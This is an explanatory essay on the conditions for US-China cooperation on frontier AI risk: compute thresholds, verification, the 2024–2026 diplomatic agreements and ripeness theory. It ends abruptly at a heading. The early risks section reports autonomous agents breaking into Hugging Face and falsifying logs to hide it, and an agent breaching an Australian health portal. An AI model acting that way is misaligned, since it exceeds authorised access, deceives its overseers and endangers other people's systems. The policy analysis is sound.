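# Conditions for great-power cooperation on frontier AI risk, including third-party verification of compliance

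## What cooperation would mean, and the three conditions for it

Great-power cooperation on frontier AI risk means any arrangement in which leading states, above all the United States and China, try to reduce dangers from advanced AI that none of them can remove alone. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the systems developers are training to surpass them. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may therefore be ordinary today.

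Governments that want to write rules need something easier to measure, and several have settled on compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI and the amount of calculation these perform. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) reprinted, describes a rough consensus that training runs of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and above deserve closer scrutiny. South Korean law refers to about 10²⁶, and a framework from the Chinese standards committee TC260 has a tier near the same level. Compute is only a proxy for danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that better algorithms and data keep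 raising what a model can do with a given amount of training compute, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time.

### Dangers that cross borders

The two governments come closest to agreeing on the danger of misuse by non-state groups. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that a model can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was developed in San Francisco or Shenzhen. The usual examples are a terrorist group that gets help designing a pathogen and a criminal gang that uses a model to attack hospitals or power grids. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives a Chinese view of the talks. In it, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University regards preventing such misuse as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

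Loss of control is more contested. It covers AI systems that act outside the limits their operators set and, at the extreme, systems that nobody can stop. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race makes loss of control more likely because safe development takes longer than careless development. They grant that the outcome is uncertain and that serious scholars doubt it. Smaller failures have already happened. The American state broadcaster Voice of America reports in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither episode came near catastrophe, but the Australian one shows how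 an American company's system can create a security problem for another government.

Accidents between rival militaries can happen without a terrorist or a runaway AI system. Xiao describes a false warning, or a cyber operation that an AI system launches by mistake, which the other side takes for a deliberate attack and has little time to examine. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about who is stronger, and each could enter a crisis expecting to win.

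### Why the United States and China dominate the question

Most of the relevant hardware is in the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research institute that tracks AI development, puts 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. The figures date from October 2026 and rest largely on customs records. They cover all AI compute, and compute for frontier training is more concentrated. The commentator Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the two countries account for nearly all of the estimated training compute in it.

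China's true share is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese computing power. Chinese firms can also rent computing power in data centres abroad, and Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally permit this.

A hardware gap of this size has not produced an equally large gap in time. Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favour a worldwide halt, guessed in late 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also guessed that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would reach the frontier in a couple of years. These guesses are rough, but they explain why cooperation starts with these two countries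 and why other states cannot stay out indefinitely.

Russia has very little of the world's counted AI compute, but it matters because of its nuclear arsenal and because the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. President Trump has raised the idea of meeting Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin to discuss denuclearization, though according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), the American and Chinese foreign ministers did not confirm the meeting in a call on 11 November. The European Union's influence comes from regulation. Its AI Act places special duties on the most capable general-purpose models, but Germany and France had only a marginal share of the world's AI computing clusters when Epoch AI counted them in May 2025.

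Other states matter because chips pass through them or stay there. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a critique of an American export rule by the Washington think tank CSIS, names Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as countries that had based their AI plans on access to compute. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. A limit that the United States and China observed only within their own borders could be evaded through such countries.

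### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Discussions of AI agreements often conflate monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party does, as a roadside camera does when it records how fast each car goes. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party complies with agreed rules. With a speed limit, somebody compares the camera's reading with the limit, allows for the camera's margin of error and decides whether the driver broke the rule. Enforcement is imposing a penalty, such as a fine, on a party found to have broken the rules.

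Monitoring can exist without verification, and verification without enforcement. A government that photographs a rival's data centres from orbit is monitoring, but it has nothing to verify until the two have agreed on a rule. An inspectorate may find a violation and have no power to punish it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use "verification" to mean checking that all parties follow the agreed rules, and they advise caution with devices that both check and punish. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise treats enforcement as a separate part of an agreement. It also assumes an opposing state willing to spend billions of dollars to evade detection.

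### Levels of cooperation

Proposals for cooperation range from talks to a complete halt. The table orders them roughly by how much each government would give up. This order combines several proposals, and some of them would put a particular step higher or lower.

| Level | What each government would do | Need for verification |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views | Explain how it sees the risks and what it is doing about them | None |
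| Incident warning | Tell the other side about a serious AI accident or attack | None to begin with |
| Shared testing methods | Trade techniques for finding dangerous abilities in a model | None for trading techniques; some for a promise to use them |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Announce a run before it starts | Some |
| Limits on development | Keep training or release within agreed bounds | High |
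| Pause | Stop advancing the frontier | Highest |

An exchange of views needs no verification because neither side's actions depend on the other's. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that official talks should stay at this level for now. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government adopts a safeguard because it thinks it is sensible, and tells the other about it. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but neither made its policy conditional on the other's.

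Incident warning takes more organisation but hardly more trust. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for such warnings. A government could still conceal an accident, but the other side would be little worse off than without the channel.

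How much verification a testing agreement needs depends on what the parties promise. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Each country can use what it learns from such an exchange regardless of what the other does. Baker and colleagues give the example of a binding rule that would require testing every frontier model for how far it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and dealing with any unmanageable risk before wide release. Under that rule, each government would want proof that the other had run the tests on the model it actually released.

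Advance notice raises a verification problem that recurs at every higher level. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, verification has to establish both that declared uses of compute are what the owner claims and that there are no undeclared uses. Announced runs are easier to check because inspectors know where to look. If one side failed to announce a run, the other would have less time to prepare, but that is probably tolerable, so imperfect verification might be good enough for advance notice.

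It is much less likely to be good enough for limits. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, has proposed agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". MacCarthy and Schonander reject this as arms control in a setting that cannot yet support it. Baker and colleagues also stress that even if inspectors can confirm that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations, someone must separately show that this limit keeps people safe.

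A pause demands the most. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the lower threshold at which other proposals begin closer scrutiny. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, would have exceeded that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Because better algorithms could continue to raise capabilities on permitted hardware, the draft also restricts research, and inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. These measures are far more intrusive than monitoring a few dozen giant data centres, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

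### The three conditions

The three conditions for a lasting deal come from research on why some wars end in a negotiated settlement while others continue until one side collapses, and why some settlements later fail. The conditions were not developed for AI, so applying them to a technological rivalry between two states at peace is an inference.

Each side must believe that it cannot win without unacceptable losses or risks. Perception matters more than the facts, since a government that wrongly expects to win next year still has little reason to settle this year. This condition comes mainly from ripeness theory, the political scientist I. William Zartman's account of when warring parties become ready to negotiate. In AI, "winning" would presumably mean a lead so large or durable that the other country could no longer counter it. Pursuing that lead would require money and would risk both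 war and losing control of the technology itself.

Each side must also believe that some agreement would leave it better off than continuing the conflict, and that the other side wants an agreement too. Even exhausted enemies may fight on if every deal they can imagine looks like defeat. An agreement between the United States and China would have to settle, among other things, whether the American lead in AI is preserved or allowed to shrink, and what happens to American controls on chip exports.

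Finally, each side must believe that the other will comply. Two parties can want the same deal and still refuse it because each expects the other to break it once it benefits from doing so. Scholars of civil wars give this fear great weight, since a party that has disarmed may be unable to recover if the other side breaks the deal. Baker and colleagues argue similarly that states may refuse to limit their own AI systems if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. Verification mainly addresses this condition. Even perfect inspections could not persuade a government to stop if it thought it was about to win or found the terms humiliating.

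The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* comes close to this framework in different terms. It argues that no effective safety agreement is possible while China believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for breaking its word. This covers the prospect of victory and the expectation of compliance, but only for China. The conflict research applies both conditions to both parties, which implies that an American government confident of winning would be just as poor a partner.

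### Why the conditions bind harder at the higher levels

A government can share its testing methods while still hoping to win the race, and it loses little if the other side proves dishonest. Agreeing to a limit or a pause means giving up something valuable in return for a rival's promise to do the same, so the decision also depends on how the government expects the race to end, the terms of the agreement and the rival's honesty. Being cheated would also do more harm. Baker and colleagues note that if only one state complies, it can end up at a disadvantage while hardly reducing the danger, because a system that the other country builds carelessly could still do damage everywhere.

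Analysts disagree about whether modest steps lead to demanding ones. MacCarthy and Schonander think that red lines and release restrictions might follow once routine contact has restored a minimum of trust. The piece from GCSP cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where states began with narrow, practical measures and built on them. These cases are encouraging, but none required a great power to hold back in a contest it hoped to win. The Council on Foreign Relations accepts that dialogue could build relationships and prepare for later negotiation, but denies that it will change how Beijing sees its interests. McGuire, now a fellow there, said after the September summit that its limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

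## What the United States and China have agreed so far

The official record runs from one day of talks in Geneva in May 2024 to a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. In that time the two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep humans in control of some military decisions. Each commitment is a sentence or two long, and the source for the most recent is an American official's television interview.

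### From Geneva to Beijing

Officials from the two countries held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to it at their California summit the previous November. The officials compared approaches to safety and risk. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. Each side published its own account, but they issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting.

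Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement, which MacCarthy and Schonander cite as a model, in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment covers only the decision to launch, not the early-warning and intelligence systems that inform it, so either country could automate those systems without breaking it.

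Biden left office in January 2025 without holding a second round of talks, and nothing from the Geneva talks required his successor to hold one. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, they dealt mainly with tariffs, rare earths and fentanyl. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among several fields with good prospects for cooperation, but the leaders made no specific commitment on it.

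AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) considered whether the leaders could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. The result was another procedural step. According to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, the leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that it would go ahead, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The first session, held four months later, was the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

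### The September texts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, also lead the AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* summarises a 28 September statement by China's commerce ministry. The ministry counted the dialogue among the results of trade consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and said that Bessent and He had already held the first session.

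Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, each government published its own version of what the leaders had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
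| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two names reflect a small diplomatic disagreement. The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, SI, instead of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The channel appears to have the same scope in both texts, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people,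 and an "SI incident" in that sense would be rare.

The purpose is modest and is the same in both versions. Bessent has mentioned more specific subjects for later sessions. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that these could include protocols for responding to uncontrollable autonomous agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Neither government's September text includes these subjects.

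Placing AI under the trade talks gives the dialogue senior sponsors who already meet often, but it also ties the dialogue to a relationship in which both sides bargain with tariffs, minerals and chips. The US Treasury, for example, helped write the November rule restricting China's access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If the trade truce collapsed, the AI talks could plausibly lapse with it, as the Geneva talks did when a new US president took office.

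### What the incident channel leaves open

In September the United States and China had only agreed to establish the channel, and Bessent still described it that way to an audience in New York on 10 November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some have likened it to the Cold War "red telephone", but adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

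Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Which incidents would prompt a warning depends on the meaning of "serious". Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That is a much lower threshold than Kyle Chan's, which is serious physical or economic harm. If the agent that broke into Australia's health data portal had broken into a Chinese one instead, the incident would have met Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would produce many warnings about minor intrusions, while a high one might exclude the early signs of something worse.

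Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A warning channel suits the first kind of incident better, because a government that has ordered an attack will not report it. A government might, however, pass on a warning about criminals misusing one of its companies' models. Sisson also thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly critical infrastructure, should quickly reach both leaders. This suggests at least two routes, one for technical staff and one for heads of government.

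Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reports. Triolo expects it to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Trade negotiators could not easily judge from an AI agent's activity logs whether the agent was still running. The two governments would also need to agree on how quickly to answer, because the channel would be of little use in a crisis if one side did not respond. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

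Disclosure is probably the hardest open issue. A useful warning about a runaway agent would have to specify which systems the agent had entered, what method it used and whether its operator had stopped it. But those details could also expose a weakness in the model or in the company's security. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

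The receiving government would also have to decide whether to believe the message, since a deliberate attacker would claim it was an accident too. If the message listed the affected computers and the times of entry, the government could check these against its own records. That would confirm what had happened, but not whether it was intentional.

### Shenzhen and the claim about military decisions

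Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day, after returning home, Bessent told CNBC about the most substantial AI result, an understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. He presented it as one of the main achievements of Trump's Asian trip, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

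Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He said the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover an AI system that picks individual targets for a drone. The second might require only that a commander approve the start of a campaign, after which machines could make thousands of decisions. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the 2024 nuclear statement, because a person can be involved in a decision without having the time or information to change it.

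Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the looser reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. He added that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

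The Chinese government's published account is consistent with what Bessent described, but it is more general and does not mention military decisions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency, reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by the end of the month how the understanding would work.

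The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement but has weaker standing. In 2024 both governments published the same commitment on one well-defined decision. In 2026 Bessent, an American cabinet member, described a broader commitment in two different ways, and China has published only a general principle. Bessent's account may be accurate, but Beijing could later deny having promised anything specific, and nobody could point to a text that shows otherwise.

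Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a three-way summit the same day. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces their declaration, which has four points, none on AI. The declaration affirms that a nuclear war must never be fought and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it does not extend the 2024 commitment on human control to Russia. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.

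### The November session and the Miami summit

The September session of the SI Dialogue, as Washington calls it, is the only one known to have taken place. China's commerce ministry regards it as the first, and both September texts refer to the "next" exchange, although some news reports described the November session as the inaugural one. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was not itself a session, but Bessent said on 10 November that it would advance the dialogue. The Taiwanese newspaper udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* then reported that the two sides had set the next session for 27 November and were working out its agenda and participants in person and online. That report is the only source for the date, and it is unconfirmed whether the session took place.

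Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade is likely to take up much of the meeting, because their trade truce expires in January. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks Beijing's immediate aim is to stop further American export controls.

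On AI, the two sides mainly carry over from Shenzhen a promise to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The Chinese account also includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. China's foreign ministry gave neither details nor a timeline for the plan, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Judging by what the September texts left unfinished, a realistic result in Miami would be a threshold for incident warnings and a named office on each side to handle them, though neither government has promised this.

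### How far the commitments go

The table shows where each outcome falls among the levels of cooperation from the previous section. These placements are judgments, because the two governments have not described their agreements in these terms.

| Outcome | Where it appears | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Each government's own account | Exchange of views |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Both governments' accounts | Declaration about use |
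| Busan summit, October 2025 | A mention in the Chinese account | No commitment |
| Plan for an AI dialogue, May 2026 | Chinese foreign ministry | Exchange of views |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments' texts | Exchange of views |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments' texts | Incident warning, not known to be working |
| Trading of testing practices, November 2026 | A speech by Bessent | Shared testing methods, expected but not agreed |
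| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | An interview with Bessent | Declaration about use |

The two declarations about use do not fit the levels neatly, because they restrict what a government may let an AI system do but not how capable a system the government may build. All the other outcomes fall in the lower half of the scale. The two countries have not agreed to announce large training runs, limit training or pause it.

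They have not agreed on verification either. The lack of verification matters little for talks and warnings, but it matters more for the military understanding, because a country that kept humans involved while its rival automated could be slower in a war. Neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance, or shown that it expects to.

### The United Nations and China's proposed AI organisation

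Beijing presents the bilateral talks as one part of a wider system. Guo said in September that China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak. The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They can assess evidence and bring governments together, but they have no power to inspect data centres or limit training runs.

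In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. At Shanghai's annual AI conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships may bring China support and markets, but they do not bind the United States. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and in the Shenzhen declaration he joined Xi and Putin in stressing state consent and warning international courts against overreach. For now, any commitment that restrains both countries will probably have to come from talks between them.

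### The dispute over what the talks should aim at

Analysts disagree about what a successful dialogue would produce. MacCarthy and Schonander's "parallel" approach calls only for a technical exchange. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University similarly told VOA that the most realistic near-term goal is to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. By that standard, even exchanging information about recent incidents and safety practices would be progress.

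Triolo puts more weight on a crisis mechanism. He thinks a warning channel could remain useful when relations are tense and a technical exchange would be most likely to stop. Chris McGuire goes much further and proposes constraints on both countries' development. He does not expect them soon, but he accepts that dialogue could meanwhile help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

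These aims are compatible, and a dialogue could pursue the first two while leaving the third for later. The disagreement matters because each aim is based on a different view of where the danger comes from. If accidents happen mainly because developers do not know how to test their models well, sharing methods would remove much of the risk. If the worst danger is that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, a warning channel would address it directly. But if competition leads developers to take shortcuts they know are dangerous, better information will not stop them, and only a mutual limit would reduce the pressure.

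The September agreement follows the first two ideas, and Bessent's speech of 10 November does not go beyond them. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, and he warned against illusions about their differences. Modest aims carry a risk, since a government can use talks to buy time. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, thinks Xi gained the chance "to keep dragging things out and keep talking" from the year's summits. Kuo was speaking of the relationship as a whole, but an AI dialogue without deadlines or defined results could serve the same purpose for either side.

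McGuire says the state of the AI race complicates any talks on cooperation. He and the Council on Foreign Relations both point to China's belief that it can still catch up.

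## Does either side believe it cannot win?

China's belief that it can still catch up matters because, according to Zartman's *Ripeness* (2000), enemies start to negotiate in earnest only after their attempts to win alone have failed and the conflict has become damaging. Workable proposals have usually been around for a long time by then. Zartman contrasts this with the older view that the parties settle when somebody finds the right compromise.

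### Ripeness theory

Zartman calls a conflict ripe when both parties see themselves in a mutually hurting stalemate and both see a way out. In such a stalemate, neither party can escalate to victory and both find the deadlock painful, though not necessarily to the same degree or for the same reasons. They see a way out when each believes that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other is also willing to look for one, even if neither yet knows what the solution will be.

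Serious negotiations can begin only when a conflict is ripe, and even then leaders and mediators can miss the moment. Governments also enter talks to rest, rearm or please outsiders, so talks alone do not prove that a conflict is ripe.

El Salvador's civil war shows what Zartman means. In November 1989 the rebel movement FMLN launched the largest offensive of the war. Its fighters entered the capital but could not dislodge the government, and the popular uprising they had hoped for did not come. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, thought the rebels learned from this that they could not win, and the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them, let alone defeat the rebels. In his view, no one could seriously imagine a negotiation before then.

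According to Zartman, a hurting stalemate depends on what the parties perceive. It exists if leaders feel trapped, even on flimsy evidence, but not yet if they ignore what an outsider considers clear evidence of an impasse. Chip counts and benchmark scores therefore cannot establish whether the United States and China are in a hurting stalemate over AI. They only indicate how hard it would be for a leader to keep believing in victory.

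Zartman's later *Ripeness revisited* (2007) describes a "soft, stable, self-serving" stalemate, in which nobody wins but nobody suffers enough to risk settling. He adds that a settlement based on pain alone tends to break down once a party thinks it can win after all, as in Vietnam between 1973 and 1975, for example. To last, an agreement must also offer both sides a future they prefer to the status quo.

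### Two objections

Several scholars have complained that the theory is circular, because analysts call a moment ripe on the grounds that talks succeeded and then use the ripeness to explain the success. Zartman replies that researchers can look for ripeness before anyone knows the outcome. They can check whether leaders speak of pain, an impasse and being unable to bear further escalation, whether casualties and costs support what they say, and whether leaders think the other side would make a deal. This is a fair answer to the charge. But Zartman admits that the theory cannot be used to predict when a party will stop trying to break out of a deadlock and start looking for a settlement, so an analyst can use it only to argue that a conflict is not ripe today, not to forecast when it will be.

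The other objection is that pain can harden a party's resolve. People who meet resistance often try harder at first. Pressure also makes the opponent applying it look worse, which seems to justify holding out, and a committed believer may take suffering as a sign that the cause is right. During the hostage crisis of 1979–81, Washington expected pressure to make Iran negotiate, but Iran's leaders took it as proof that the United States had not changed.

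Zartman answers that we should expect some resistance, because parties learn they are stuck only by trying to escape. He thinks the ripe moment comes later for true believers, but that in the end they "must eat too". The second part of this answer is weak, because if pain can lead either to talks or to defiance of unspecified length, few cases could refute the theory.

### Readiness theory and a statistical test

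The psychologist Dean Pruitt tried to fix some of these problems. In *Whither Ripeness Theory?* (2005), he replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a conflict is ripe with the question of how ready each party is. A party's readiness depends on its motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that negotiation will work. Motivation grows as the party sees that it is not winning and as the costs or risks of continuing become intolerable. Pruitt's *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict* (2015) adds pressure from powerful outsiders as another source of readiness, and notes that exploratory contacts need less readiness than formal negotiations.

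Pruitt's article compares the Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, the end of apartheid in South Africa and the Northern Ireland peace process. In each case, optimism grew mainly through secret contacts, which lasted about four months near Oslo and about nine years in Northern Ireland. At least one other secret channel carried much the same message, which made that message more believable. All three conflicts ended in an agreement, though the Oslo settlement lasted only seven years. Because Pruitt included no failed cases, his article cannot show how often similar contacts produce no agreement.

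Pechenkina and Thomas (2020), in *Battle Stalemates and Rebel Negotiation Attempts in Civil Wars*, tested part of the theory statistically. They studied 63 pairs of African governments and rebel groups that fought between 1997 and 2010, and recorded month by month who won the battles and when the rebels proposed talks. More stalemated battles shortened the time until the rebels made an offer. But stalemates had no detectable effect on when formal negotiations began; only rebel gains on the battlefield did.

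The likely reason is that the two sides read a draw differently. Rebels see a draw as proof that they can stand up to the state, while a government still in power can tolerate a draw and becomes willing to talk when it starts losing ground. The study measures battles rather than beliefs, so it tests only the objective half of Zartman's theory. *Outside the Battlefield*, a study of how civil wars reach settlements, calls the wider findings on stalemate and settlement mixed.

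Extending this pattern from African civil wars to AI is a large leap. If it did carry over, China would be interested in a draw sooner than the United States, which would seriously consider one only when it saw its lead shrinking.

### Is there a deadlock?

The size of the American lead over China depends on what is measured. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Scher and colleagues guessed six months. The American lead in computing power is much larger, at roughly seven to one.

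Each government can therefore find evidence that it could win. American officials can point to chips. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told Congress the United States has a "substantial lead" in them. Chinese officials can point to their country's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* describes worry in Washington about these models because they are nearly as powerful as American ones and much cheaper to use.

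The gap in models may also be hard to widen. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American frontier models since at least late 2024. Bessent calls this practice of training one model on another's output a polite form of theft. If the accusation is right, Chinese firms obtain part of every American advance. That would make it harder for the United States to extend its lead, but it would not help China overtake it, because China can only copy advances that American firms have already made.

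These conditions could produce a stalemate, but if McGuire is right, they have so far given China hope instead. McGuire is a former American official interpreting what China thinks, and there is much less direct evidence from Chinese decision-makers.

American leaders have been more explicit. At an event in Washington on 8 September, Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. In remarks that month he said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He was partly addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But his words match policy. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that his plan for the dialogue with China contains no commitment to slow AI development.

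President Trump sounds more confident than Bessent. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and promised to block anything that would "control or stifle" it.

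Reports differ on a word he used just before this. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) has him rejecting "globalist regulation", but Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on the White House press pool, has "robust regulation". If he objects only to globalist rules, he might still sign a limit with China alone, but he probably would not if he objects to robust rules.

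Beijing does not appear to have directly answered calls to slow down. Xi Jinping has asked for coordination on safety risks, but he also told the Shenzhen gathering that the digital economy and AI are "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged wider use of the technology. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank and not a government spokesman, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". A stalemate would satisfy that demand, taken literally. But Gao went on to speak of pushing forward "AI leadership", so he may want more than a stalemate.

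### Why Bessent's argument points away from a deal

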